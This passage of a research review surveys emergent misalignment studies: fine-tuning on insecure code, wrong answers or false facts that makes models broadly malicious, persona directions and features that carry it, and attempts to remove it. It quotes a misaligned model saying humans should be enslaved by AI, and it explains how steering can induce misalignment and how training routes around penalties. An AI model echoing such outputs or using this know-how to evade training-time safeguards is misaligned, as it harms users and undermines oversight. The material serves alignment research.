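Tests of recall can't show whether conflicting data also changes how a model treats people. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues published the insecure-code experiment, which showed that narrow training can change a model's behaviour towards people. After training on the 6,000 examples, OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. Quanta Magazine reports that when a researcher asked for three philosophical thoughts, the reply included "Humans should be enslaved by AI".

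The 20% rate of malicious answers comes from eight questions Betley and colleagues selected. On 48 questions they fixed in advance, the rate was 6%, as Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeats the experiment on GPT-4o and reports the largest increase, 23 percentage points, on a test of deception. This may be because giving users insecure code without telling them is itself deceptive.

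### The same code with an innocent reason

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two control datasets on which Betley and colleagues also trained models. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure replies but had the user ask for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Neither dataset made models broadly misaligned on ordinary questions.

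The teaching control is the more informative one because its replies were identical to those in the insecure-code data, so insecure code alone wasn't enough to cause the misalignment. Betley and colleagues suggested that the request matters because it gives the assistant a non-malicious reason to write insecure code. But the request also makes insecure code a more likely reply, so the teaching data conflicts less with what the model has learned. Because the control changes both the implied intention and the degree of conflict, it can't show which of them matters.

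Later results make the control less clear-cut. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the teaching data and found almost no misalignment on ordinary questions. When they worded the questions like the training requests, as if from someone preparing class materials, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with either wording. The innocent reason may therefore have confined the misalignment to one context rather than preventing it, although only 0.3% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned in the same test.

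Nadaf compared the two datasets on a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The first optimizer step on insecure code would have raised the probability of misaligned answers, relative to aligned ones, slightly more than the first step on the teaching data. The difference was about 7% of the effect the two steps shared. But after 375 steps, models trained on insecure code gave 1.8% to 5.2% misaligned answers, and models trained on the teaching data gave 4.5% to 8.0%, so the innocent reason did not visibly reduce misalignment in this model.

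### Obsolete bird names

Training can also change a model broadly when the data contains nothing harmful. In a later experiment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to name birds using 208 names from John James Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) that are no longer in use. The model began to answer questions on other subjects like a person from the nineteenth century, although learning only to use old names for birds would have fit the training data equally well.

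The effect was much weaker in open models, but Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) strengthened it in *Homeopathic Learning*. They trained Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4b-it on 600 examples in which a user called Michael asked for a bird and received an obsolete name. At most 10% of the models' later answers to Michael sounded nineteenth-century. They then added 20,000 examples in which users called James or Alice received still-current names from the same book. The rate for Michael rose to 72% in Qwen and 77% in Gemma, and stayed low for other users.

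Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the 600 examples, the name Michael and the request for a bird always occur together, so either could be the cue for the old style. The added examples rule out the request for a bird, which leaves Michael. The extra training steps alone don't explain the increase. When the researchers gave Gemma the same total number of examples but only 100 with obsolete names, the rate was 7.7%.

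The birds have little in common, but their names all suggest a writer from the same period. If the effects of many examples add up, this shared association can come to dominate, as could whatever the insecure-code examples have in common. An explanation of emergent misalignment should therefore also cover cases like this one, where the broad change has nothing to do with harm.

### Five levels of wrongness

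Wrong answers are an intermediate case, because they conflict with what a model has learned but needn't hurt anyone. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that fine-tuning GPT-4o on incorrect answers in any of eight subjects, including law, car maintenance and mathematics, misaligned it more than fine-tuning on insecure code did. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues asked whether the amount of misalignment depends on how strongly the answers conflict with what the model has learned.

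The researchers used questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports. They used a system prompt to instruct the model to answer each question incorrectly. The model then rewrote each wrong answer three times, making it more wrong each time. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, rated all the answers for wrongness from 1 to 10, and the researchers sorted them into five levels with 1,672 questions at each. They removed the system prompts, so the training data contained only questions and answers.

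The table shows examples from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B. The mathematics question asks for 90% of half of 240, which is 108.

| Level | Mathematics | Where is the Eiffel Tower? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110, after correct working | Madrid |
| 3 | 324, after misreading "half" as "three times" | London |
| 5 | 240, after several errors | Floating in the Gulf of Mexico |

It isn't obvious why Madrid should be rated less wrong than London, but the ratings are more convincing for mathematics, where a slip in the last line is clearly less serious than a misread question.

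Villegas-Suarez and colleagues measured the model's beliefs in two ways. The first was a multiple-choice question whose six options were the true answer and one wrong answer from each level. They rotated the order of the options and averaged the probability the model gave each one. The second was a truthfulness probe, a linear classifier that uses the model's activations to score how true the model represents a statement to be. They reported the probe's results as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 means the probe does no better than chance.

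They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on each level with LoRA and tested it on two sets of questions unrelated to the training data, one from Betley and colleagues and one from researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (the "AISI questions"). On the Betley questions, the model gave misaligned answers 4% of the time after training on the mildest mathematics errors and over 60% of the time after training on the worst.

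In every domain, misalignment increased with the model's original disbelief in the training answers. The correlation was above 0.8 on the Betley questions and above 0.7 on the AISI questions, though each domain had only a handful of datasets. The researchers also found the pattern in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-4-31B. Trivia training lowered MMLU scores somewhat and cooking training weakened instruction-following, but these losses did not grow as the answers became more wrong, so damage to the model is unlikely to explain the trend.

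On the Betley questions, misalignment rose at a similar rate in all four domains. A single switch would produce this pattern if every dataset moved it. But the researchers wrote all the datasets with similar prompts and in a similar style, which could also make their effects alike.

### Three measures that disagree

The fine-tuned model wrote wrong answers but still preferred the true ones on multiple-choice questions. The more wrong the training answers were, the less well the probe could distinguish answers of that kind from true ones. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues call the disagreement among these three results "internal inconsistency" and suggest that it causes the misalignment.

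However, the multiple-choice result may reflect the test's format more than the model's beliefs. The training data contained no lettered options, so the model may not have carried its new habit over to them. Having it judge complete answers in the style of the training data as true or false would help show whether it still prefers the truth outside the multiple-choice format.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that fine-tuning on subtly incorrect answers misaligned GPT-4o slightly more than fine-tuning on obviously incorrect ones. Scoring may explain part of the difference, because models trained on obviously incorrect answers more often gave absurd or satirical replies, which the judge counted as incoherent instead of misaligned.

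The mild errors in the two studies also differed in kind. The subtly wrong advice contained technical detail that made the errors hard to notice, so it could look like deliberate deception, while the mildest mathematics errors in Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' data look like carelessness. Whether an error looks deliberate or careless may therefore matter as much as its size.

### Changing one fact

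Developers would rarely train a model on thousands of absurd answers, but they do train models on updated facts. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues therefore collected 20 facts and kept the 12 that the base model clearly treated as true, including the outcome of the Brexit referendum, the legalisation of cannabis in Germany and which ocean is the largest. The other eight all concerned events after the model's training data ended, so there was no learned association to contradict.

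For each fact, they wrote 120 questions that did not assume either outcome. One asked about Britain's relationship with the EU, for instance, and another asked for help planning a weekend in Paris from London. The model answered the questions under different system prompts, which the researchers again removed before training. This produced two kinds of false dataset:

- For the instructed-false data, the prompt told the model to answer questions on the topic incorrectly, on the basis of a stated false claim, and never to admit that the claim was false.
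- For the immersive-false data, the prompt described a world in which the claim was true, with its consequences, and told the model that it knew the claim to be true.

Answers in both datasets could state that Britain had stayed in the EU, and none openly called the claim false. For the instructed-false data, a second model removed answers that gave the true outcome or hinted, even through irony, that the claim was wrong. A third dataset, with true answers, served as a control.

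The researchers then used the truthfulness probe to measure the surviving belief in the original fact:

surviving belief = (average score of true statements − average score of false statements) / s

where s is the standard deviation of the probe's scores on unrelated prompts. Suppose the true statements about Brexit average 2.0, the false ones average 0.5 and s is 1.5. The surviving belief is then 1.0. If training reverses the two averages, it becomes −1.0, which means that the model now represents the false version as the truer one.

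All the models trained on instructed-false data stated the false fact, but they differed in how much of the original belief they retained. Models that retained more of it were more misaligned, with a correlation of 0.96 on the Betley questions and 0.77 on the AISI questions.

The model trained on a false claim about Pluto was an exception because it was more misaligned than its surviving belief predicted. The researchers offer no explanation. They appear to have left Pluto out when calculating the correlation of 0.96, which would make the fit look better than it was. The correlations are also imprecise because they are based on so few facts. A correlation of 0.77 across 11 facts is compatible with a true value between about 0.3 and 0.9.

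Knowledge was again largely intact. In the two cases the researchers checked, Brexit and German cannabis law, MMLU scores stayed within about a point of the original model's. However, training on instructed-false data lowered instruction-following scores by five to eight points compared with training on the truth.

### A coherent story misaligned the model less

The same false fact caused less misalignment when the data presented it as part of a coherent world. Immersive-false data misaligned the model less than instructed-false data for 11 of the 12 facts on both sets of questions. For the twelfth, about mitochondria, the two kinds of data misaligned the model equally on the AISI questions, but immersive-false data misaligned it less on the Betley questions.

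The difference was largest for textbook facts about Pluto, mitochondria and the largest ocean. It almost disappeared for some recent news, such as Jon Fosse's Nobel Prize. A model has probably seen textbook facts stated far more often than recent news, so instructions to contradict them may leave more of the original belief in place.

After training on immersive-false data, surviving belief was below zero for most facts. This fits the idea that a model becomes misaligned when it states things that it still represents as false. But among models with the same surviving belief, misalignment rose more slowly with immersive-false data than with instructed-false data, so the way the answers were produced must also have mattered in some way that the probe did not measure.

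Developers would have trouble spotting the riskier dataset in advance. A safety classifier and a judge model each flagged at most about 2% of the answers in any false-fact dataset. Persona vectors, directions that track traits such as dishonesty, responded to the false facts but did not reliably show which dataset would misalign the model more.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues see a risk here for routine updates, but they trained only on false replacements. A model's earlier training data may include other evidence for a real change, which could make the new fact easier to learn.

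### How deeply a model believes an implanted fact

The argument depends on whether a probe can measure belief. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used a broader set of tests. They counted a belief as deep if the model applied it to related problems, kept it under challenge and represented it internally as it does a true statement. They implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B using three methods:

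- a persuasive system prompt
- AlphaEdit, which changes selected weights directly
- synthetic document fine-tuning, in which the model trains on thousands of generated articles, textbook pages and other texts that treat the fact as true

AlphaEdit often taught the model a single statement but not its consequences. Prompting did better at first. A model told in its prompt that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F used that temperature in related tasks, but models often gave up such beliefs when a second model argued against them. Training on synthetic documents produced beliefs that usually survived both four rounds of argument and instructions to reason from first principles. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an attempt to combine prompting with document training by training a model on documents to believe whatever facts its prompt lists. This worked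 better than prompting alone, but the model still gave up the beliefs under repeated pushback.

Slocum and colleagues' standard truth probe scored most of the prompted facts as true, much like facts the model had learned from documents, so it did not reveal that the prompted beliefs were weak. A low surviving belief on a similar probe therefore doesn't prove that a model has fully accepted a false fact. Researchers would also need to challenge the immersive-false models in conversation to find out whether they had done so.

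A high surviving belief is also ambiguous. Slocum and colleagues trained a stricter probe specifically to separate implanted falsehoods from the truth, and it succeeded for all but the most plausible falsehoods. But the probe relied partly on how ordinary a statement seemed, so they caution that a model can represent a statement differently from known truths without disbelieving it.

How well the documents instilled a belief depended heavily on the claim's plausibility. The model readily accepted an invented recent event, but its belief in an obviously false claim was fragile. After training on documents stating that gravity follows an inverse cube law, it used that law to solve physics problems, yet it could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text about it. The model was clearly inconsistent, although nothing in the method told it to lie. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues have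 not tested synthetic documents, but if inconsistency is enough to cause misalignment, the model trained on the false law of gravity should also behave badly on unrelated questions.

### Problems with internal inconsistency as the cause

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues chose the training data and only measured the surviving belief afterwards, so anything else that varies with that belief could be the real cause of the misaligned behaviour. For example, very wrong answers are also less probable, more suggestive of dishonesty and likely to require larger changes to the weights.

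Their two sets of experiments also measure different kinds of inconsistency. With the five levels of wrongness, misalignment was highest where the probe had the most difficulty distinguishing the trained kind of answer from the truth, and the inconsistency is between the probe and the multiple-choice answers. With single facts, misalignment was highest where the probe still separated the two clearly, and the inconsistency is between the probe and the model's stated answers. Both patterns can support the same explanation only if researchers can define inconsistency before the experiment.

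The improbability of the training data, measured by the model's loss, could explain some of the results. Dubiński and colleagues trained two models on wrong trivia answers, some written by the model itself and others increasingly unlike its own writing. Misalignment increased with the average loss on the data, at least when the test prompts resembled the training prompts. Answers that are more wrong generally have a higher loss, so Villegas-Suarez and colleagues would need datasets with equal loss but different degrees of wrongness to separate the two effects.

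The prompts used to write the data could also have left traces in it. The same model wrote both kinds of false answers, but it was told to deceive when writing the instructed-false ones and to be sincere when writing the immersive-false ones. Clarke and colleagues show that hidden traits can pass between copies of a model. They told Qwen3-8B always to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, all for a user called Michael. They then trained another copy on these lists and 100,000 ordinary ones. That copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time, although the lists contained no German.

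Two findings suggest that misalignment doesn't require such traces. The traces should pass only between copies of the same model, but Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 became more misaligned from wrong answers written by Qwen3-32B (21.6%) than from its own (11.6%) when the prompt from training was present. OpenAI's researchers also misaligned the reasoning model o3-mini through reinforcement learning, by rewarding incorrect answers without supplying any text to imitate. Traces could still account for part of the difference between instructed-false and immersive-false data.

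### Inferring who is speaking

Another explanation is that the model learns what kind of speaker would give such answers. According to the persona selection model, as summarised in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026), a language model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining, and later training selects one of them as the assistant. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) applies this to insecure code, which fits a malicious or sarcastic character better than a competent assistant. Training on insecure code makes the model more likely to adopt such a character, which behaves badly on other subjects too.

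This would explain why misalignment increases as the training answers get more wrong. Suppose a careless but honest tutor gives a slightly wrong sum 2.5 times as often as a liar, who has many wrong answers to choose from, and that the liar is 1,000 times as likely as the tutor to place the Eiffel Tower in the Gulf of Mexico. The tutor is then the more likely source of a dataset of small slips, and the liar of a dataset of absurd answers. The same reasoning applies to the bird names, which suggest a nineteenth-century writer, and to the teaching control, in which an honest assistant would also write insecure code.

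It could also explain the difference between the two kinds of false fact. Someone who makes a false claim about Brexit may be sincere if they describe a world consistent with it, but may seem more likely to be lying if they don't. The model can infer lying only if it has learned that the claim is false, so the speaker explanation also predicts more misalignment when the claim contradicts something the model has learned more strongly.

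Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) provide some support in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Fine-tuning models on human-written web documents about villains and domination did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning them on the same content rewritten as instructions and responses did. In a response, the assistant itself is speaking, whereas in a document, someone else is describing a villain. The format may also contribute, since the tests consist of questions and answers too.

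The o3-mini experiment offers more direct evidence, because reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering. After OpenAI's researchers rewarded the model for incorrect advice, these steps referred more often to characters other than ChatGPT, including a "bad boy" persona. Such text doesn't necessarily reveal what caused an answer, but the speaker explanation, unlike internal inconsistency, predicts these references.

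Role-playing is a useful comparison because it lets a model say false things without any intention to deceive. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to speak as various historical figures, using 300 answers for each. The model adopted the characters almost perfectly, but a probe's truth score for false claims the figures would have believed rose by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 is the average true one. When challenged, the model defended these claims just 14% of the time.

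In a model with emergent misalignment, false statements that denied or endorsed historical atrocities rose by 0.28 on the same scale, and the model defended false claims 56% of the time. Misalignment therefore changes how models represent some falsehoods, rather than only leading them to say things they represent as false.

The role-playing models state falsehoods while still representing them as false, which Villegas-Suarez and colleagues blame for misalignment. If this is enough to cause misalignment, a model trained to speak as Aristotle should give harmful answers to modern users. If the implied speaker matters, the model should instead behave like a sincere person with outdated beliefs.

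The speaker explanation also has weaknesses. It fits many results after the fact, because researchers can usually think of a character who would have written a given dataset. It also doesn't predict how consistent the new character will be, as *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* points out. If a model weighed evidence about the speaker, thousands of similar examples should make it almost certain of the speaker's character, yet misaligned models often still answer normally.

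### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The effects of belief and of the implied speaker are hard to separate because an answer looks dishonest only to a model that has learned the truth. Teaching the false fact from documents before training on the false answers would not separate them, because it would both remove the inconsistency and make the speaker seem honest. The experiments in the table separate them better.

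| Experiment | Internal inconsistency | Inferred speaker | Traces of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on instructed-false answers about events unknown to the model | Little misalignment | Little misalignment | Misalignment |
| Train on the same false answers, but have users ask for wrong options for a quiz | Misalignment, if the model still represents the truth | Little misalignment | Misalignment |
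| Train on instructed-false answers, then on documents that make the model accept the false fact | Misalignment falls | Misalignment persists | Misalignment persists |

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues could run the first experiment with the facts that they discarded, since the model had no belief about those events.

The quiz experiment would apply the logic of the teaching control to facts. Researchers would have to check that surviving belief after training was about as high as without the quiz setting. They would also need to test the model with and without mentioning a quiz, because GPT-4.1's misalignment after the teaching data appeared mainly in prompts that resembled its training. A supporter of the inconsistency explanation could object that writing a wrong option isn't the same as asserting it, but then the explanation would already depend on what the speaker intends.

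The last experiment changes the model's belief after it has learned from the false answers, so it tests most directly whether inconsistency keeps misalignment going. It needs a control group that trains on an equal number of documents about something else. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment caused by insecure code, so almost any further training might reduce it. Only if misalignment falls more in the group that comes to accept the false fact than in the control group would the result be evidence that internal inconsistency keeps it going.

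## Adding and removing internal directions that carry misalignment

If narrow training changes the kind of speaker a model imitates, something inside the network must represent the speaker. Changing that representation directly should change the model's behavior without any harmful training data. Researchers remove a direction from the residual stream of a misaligned model to test whether the misbehavior depends on it, or they add the direction to a model without the narrow training to test whether it is enough to cause misbehavior.

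### How to compute a direction and change it

Most of these experiments start from a difference of averages. Suppose the residual stream had only two dimensions, and its average was (3, 2) over misaligned answers and (1, 0.5) over aligned ones. The difference is (2, 1.5), which has length 2.5, so the direction with length one is u = (0.8, 0.6). An activation h = (5, 0) has an inner product of 4 with u. The two interventions are then

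removal: h − (h·u)u = (1.8, −2.4)

addition of 3 units: h + 3u = (7.4, 1.8)

After removal, the activation has no component along u. In a real model, researchers make the same change at every token position in one or more layers, without altering the weights. Later layers then compute their outputs from the changed activations.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic automated this procedure in 2025 and called the results persona vectors. Their method needs only a plain-language description of a trait. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the vector is the difference between the average activations of two groups of answers, and that adding it strengthens the trait while subtracting it suppresses the trait. According to The Decoder, the traits included evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate, and the models included Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.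 The vectors also predicted how fine-tuning would change a model's traits. But Nadaf notes that negative traits tended to rise together, and that steering at a single layer didn't always stop a model from acquiring a negative trait.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) used a difference of averages to compute a direction for emergent misalignment. According to Nadaf's summary, removing this direction at every layer cut one model's rate of misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%. Removing it only at layer 24, where they had computed it, cut the rate to 4%.

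### OpenAI's persona features

A difference of averages can mix several properties into one vector. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI paper, tries to separate them with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. The autoencoder was trained on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o and had 2.1 million features.

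Researchers ran 44 test prompts through GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning it on bad advice, and picked the 1,000 features whose average activation had risen most. They then added each feature to the original GPT-4o and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving at least 90% of the answers coherent. Subtracting the same features from misaligned models reduced their misalignment.

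The most powerful of the ten, the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters and to prompts that try to bypass a model's safeguards by giving it a persona. Several others respond to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately bad advice. The increase in the toxic persona feature's activity perfectly separated the misaligned models in the main experiments from the aligned ones. The feature was already much more active when only 5% of the training answers were bad and the misalignment score was still 0%. Misaligned answers appeared once the share of bad answers reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

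The ten features have different effects. Adding the toxic persona feature makes GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but doesn't make it less accurate, while adding one of the sarcasm features causes factual errors. The ten features' directions overlap more than those of random features, but they are not identical. This resembles the earlier example of ten overlapping harmful features, where removing the average direction would look like turning off a switch.

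Vetter and colleagues used the same approach on four open models. Adding a single feature to an aligned model produced misalignment rates of up to 62%, and steering single features in misaligned models brought their rates nearly back to normal.

Fine-tuning also weakens some features. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examines the 1,000 features at the other end of the ranking. Strengthening some of them re-aligned misaligned models, but suppressing many of the same features in the original model caused little misalignment. Strengthening a feature can therefore correct misalignment even when suppressing it isn't enough to cause misalignment, so both tests are necessary.

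### A persona subspace found before any harmful training

All of these researchers except Chen and colleagues used a misaligned model to decide which directions mattered. Nadaf instead chose the directions in advance, using only the ordinary Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The model wrote a plain answer to each prompt, then read that answer twice, once after a system prompt describing the writer as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the writer as cautious. The answer was identical both times, so any difference in the model's activations over it came from the prompt's description of the writer.

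Nadaf did this with 12 prompts in each of four subjects (medicine, finance, sports and code) and kept the four directions that best captured the differences in each subject. The resulting subspaces were similar, with an average overlap of 0.51 on a scale from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical), compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces of the same size. A contrast between writing styles, such as formal and casual, gave an even higher overlap across subjects (0.80). But only about 18% of the shared persona subspace lay inside the shared style subspace, so the persona directions did not just capture style.

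In the main experiments, Nadaf fine-tuned the model with LoRA on risky financial advice. At every training step, Nadaf removed up to four persona directions from the residual stream at each of layers 18, 24 and 30 of the model's 48. Nadaf switched off the removal before testing, so the test measured what the weights had learned. The table gives the share of misaligned answers across 83 groups of test questions.

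| Intervention | Persona directions | Random directions | No intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove from activations throughout training | 0.0% | 27.5% | 27.7% |
| Remove from activations of a finished misaligned model | 17.7% | 28.2% | 27.9% |

The model trained without the persona directions also wrote more coherent answers than the misaligned model, so damage to its language doesn't explain the result. The persona directions overlap considerably with a direction that distinguishes the assistant from other characters. When Nadaf removed that overlap and repeated the experiment, the rate was still 0.0%. It was also 0.0% when the training data was about extreme sports, compared with 25.9% without the intervention.

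Removing the directions after training eliminated only about a third of the misalignment. Nadaf suggests that a trained model may also express its misalignment in other ways, or that the removal may have been too weak. The second explanation is plausible because Soligo and colleagues got a much larger effect when they removed their direction at every layer instead of at one.

A weakness of the random control is that four random directions in a stream with 5,120 dimensions carry on average about 0.08% of its squared length, while the persona directions carry much more. Removing any four directions that the model uses heavily might therefore have had some effect. Nadaf did not test this, and used only one random set.

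For the addition test, Nadaf added the leading persona direction at each of the three layers to a model with no harmful fine-tuning. The dose is the length of the added vector as a fraction of the typical activation length at that layer. The mean alignment score is out of 100.

| Dose | Misaligned answers | Mean alignment score | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0% | 94.0 | 100% |
| 0.15 | 0.3% | 90.9 | 100% |
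| 0.20 | 5.6% | 79.9 | 100% |
| 0.25 | 19.8% | 61.5 | 100% |
| 0.30 | 45.4% | 38.8 | 98.1% |
| 0.50 | 5.4% | 7.0 | 4.7% |

Random vectors of the same length caused no misalignment at doses up to 0.30. At 0.30, the persona direction misaligned the model more than fine-tuning on bad advice had. The misalignment rate fell at 0.50 only because most answers had become gibberish, which doesn't count as misaligned. Of the few answers that were still coherent, 87% were misaligned.

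### What the removal cost

Removing the persona directions during training also eliminated the narrow behaviour the data was supposed to teach. The model gave reckless advice on 90% of financial questions without the intervention and on none with it. Nadaf had set the maximum acceptable loss at five percentage points in advance, so the intervention failed by that standard.

The figure is less informative than it looks, because the same alignment score determined both results. An intervention that raises this score on every question automatically lowers the rate of reckless financial advice. The collapse could mean that the intervention prevented a general disposition from forming, or that it left the model unable to play a bad character at all. Nadaf did not test whether the model could still play one on request.

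The model may instead have learned to give bad advice only when the persona directions are missing, since they were removed while it trained on the financial data and restored for the test questions. The bad behaviour would then have formed but not appeared in the test, which would explain the first result in the table. Nadaf could check this by testing the model with the directions still removed, but none of the listed experiments does so.

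Nadaf worked alone on one model and used an open model as the judge. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) partially replicates the results in Qwen2.5 models of other sizes. Nadaf reports that removing a persona direction throughout one of their LoRA runs reduced the misalignment rate from 4.75% to 1.6%, while removing a random direction left it at 4.4%. In full fine-tuning of a 32-billion-parameter model, removing the persona direction reduced the rate from 21.4% to 9.8%. Both reductions are clear, but a good deal of misalignment remained.

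Drake and Eberstadt also found that the training method determines whether a model uses the persona direction. When they trained the 32-billion-parameter model on insecure code, 3.4% of its answers were misaligned after low-rank LoRA, compared with 0.3% after full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning moved the activations slightly away from the persona direction.

### The first training step

If the persona subspace exists beforehand, training might start to use it immediately. Nadaf therefore examined the very first update, before training could have built anything new. For each of a set of unrelated questions, Nadaf took one misaligned and one aligned answer of similar length and defined

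margin = log p(misaligned answer) − log p(aligned answer)

The inner product of the first weight update with the gradient of the margin predicts how much the update will raise the margin. This applies the reasoning behind Ren and Sutherland's formula to a preference between two whole answers. To compare datasets, Nadaf converted the inner products to cosines, which are 1 when the update points exactly in the direction that raises the margin fastest.

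| Data for the first update | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Insecure code | 0.0194 |
| The same code, requested for teaching | 0.0179 |
| Secure code | 0.0184 |
| Ordinary helpful chat | 0.0235 |
| Insecure code, mismatched with the requests | 0.0317 |
| Random update | 0.000003 |

Insecure code and the same code presented for teaching had slightly different effects, and the difference was statistically reliable, but ordinary chat raised the margin for misaligned answers more than either. The first training step on almost any text makes misaligned answers relatively more likely, and Nadaf doesn't know why. So the size of the effect can't be used to identify harmful data unless the comparison dataset is nearly identical.

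The predictions correlated at about 0.8 with the changes in margin that Nadaf later measured for different questions. The correlation was already this strong at step 20 and hardly changed through step 375. But the first step on one dataset predicted the results of training on the other almost as well, so the predictions mainly show which questions are easy to shift. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's activations on the test questions before narrow training could predict its alignment scores on them afterwards.

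The first-step result measures only the probabilities of answers, so it shows that some tendency toward misaligned answers exists from the first step, but not which internal directions carry it. Nadaf presents the result as evidence that fine-tuning uses the persona subspace from the start. Measuring how far the first update moves the activations along the persona directions would test that claim directly.

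### Why editing the weights failed

A developer might prefer to train normally and then delete the harmful change from the weights. Nadaf tried this in three ways:

- The first attempt tried to separate the model's general disposition to behave badly from its ability to portray a bad writer, and to remove only the disposition. It reduced the ability at least as much.
- The second subtracted the persona component from the weight changes that training had made. This component was only 0.3% of the total change, and subtracting it didn't reduce misalignment.
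- The third removed the persona directions from the matrices that write to the residual stream. Nadaf then added the persona direction to the activations of the edited model, and misalignment appeared at the same dose as before, 0.15. When Nadaf extracted the persona directions again from this model, about 97% of the new set lay in the subspace that the edit had cleared.

Nadaf tried blocking weight updates along the persona directions during training, without intervening on the activations, but this also failed. The misalignment rate was 26.6% with the block and 26.7% without it.

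The weight changes that cause misalignment evidently don't have to point along the activation direction that later expresses it, because later layers can convert one vector into another. A developer who has found a direction in the activations therefore doesn't yet know which weights to edit. All three edits used the same simple method to translate activation directions into weight directions, so a better method might work. Nadaf also judged these edits by log-probabilities, not by the answers the models wrote.

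### Penalising features during training

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tried to prevent misalignment without losing the narrow behaviour. They worked with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used a sparse autoencoder to find 20 features at layer 20 that could both cause and repair misalignment. They then fine-tuned the model on incorrect financial advice with an added penalty:

total loss = fine-tuning loss + λ × Σ (harmful change in feature k)²

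The loss penalizes only increases in features associated with misalignment and only decreases in features that misalignment normally weakens, both measured relative to a frozen copy of the original model. For example, if a feature associated with misalignment has a value of 2.0 in the original, a rise to 2.5 adds 0.25λ to the loss, while a fall to 1.5 adds nothing.

Without the penalty, 40% of the answers to the general test questions were misaligned. The rate fell to 21% with λ at 1,000 and to 2.8% with λ at 100,000. At the higher setting, 12% of the answers were incoherent. Freezing the layers after layer 20 gave a similar reduction, from 38% to 3%, with almost no extra incoherence. Penalising random features did not have the same effect. In all these cases, the model still learned to give incorrect financial advice.

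But when Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more epochs, misalignment gradually came back, even with a strong penalty. To check whether the later layers had learned to work around the penalty, they froze those layers, and the misalignment still came back. They then replaced the misaligned model's layer-20 activations with the original model's while the misaligned model generated each word, and the misalignment disappeared. The harmful signal must therefore already have been present at layer 20, in a form the penalty did not cover.

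A new search at layer 20 found other features that could steer the model toward misalignment. Penalising both sets from the start kept misalignment lower over the longer training. This supports Ustaomeroglu and Qu's explanation that the earlier layers had produced misalignment by another route, though they don't claim to have identified the exact route. Chen and colleagues had a similar failure when they penalised movement along a trait's persona vector, and training produced the trait through other directions.

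### Whether projection and penalty disagree

Nadaf contrasts these failures with a hard projection, which removes the persona directions completely. After a second epoch, the misalignment rate was still only 0.024%, compared with 25.3% without the intervention. One difference is that training can override a penalty if doing so lowers the training loss enough, but it can't override a projection.

But that doesn't explain why other routes would be closed. Nadaf's projection removed at most four directions per layer and left more than 5,000 available. If Llama could learn to misbehave through features that weren't penalised, Qwen should in principle have been able to do the same. There are at least three better explanations:

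- Ustaomeroglu and Qu's model kept giving bad financial advice, while Nadaf's model gave none when tested. If Nadaf's model never learned the narrow behaviour, it had nothing to generalise, whatever routes were open.
- The penalty only prevented features from moving beyond their normal level. The projection removed the normal level as well, at three layers instead of one, and may have disabled the model's ability to represent a reckless writer.
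- Two epochs may not have been long enough for misalignment to return in Nadaf's experiment.

The results are therefore compatible. Both experiments suggest that training usually produces misalignment through a small set of directions, because blocking those directions prevents most of it at first. Only *BLOCK-EM* tests whether a model can become misaligned by other means as it continues to learn the bad advice, and in that experiment the model did. A direct comparison would apply both methods to the same directions in the same model, train for the same length of time, and score the financial advice separately from general alignment.

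The details of an intervention can reverse its effect. Nadaf reports that Drake and Eberstadt subtracted a fixed amount of the persona direction throughout one training run, instead of removing however much of it was present. Misalignment rose from 24% to 51%, while subtracting a random vector lowered it. They attribute the rise to training overcompensating for the subtraction. This was a single run on a seven-billion-parameter model, but it is a good reason not to treat "removing a direction" as one method.

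### Misalignment from a rank-1 adapter

Another way to look for a single cause is to limit how much training can change. A rank-1 LoRA adapter adds the product of two vectors to a matrix, so the layer's output for an input x becomes

Wx + (a·x)b

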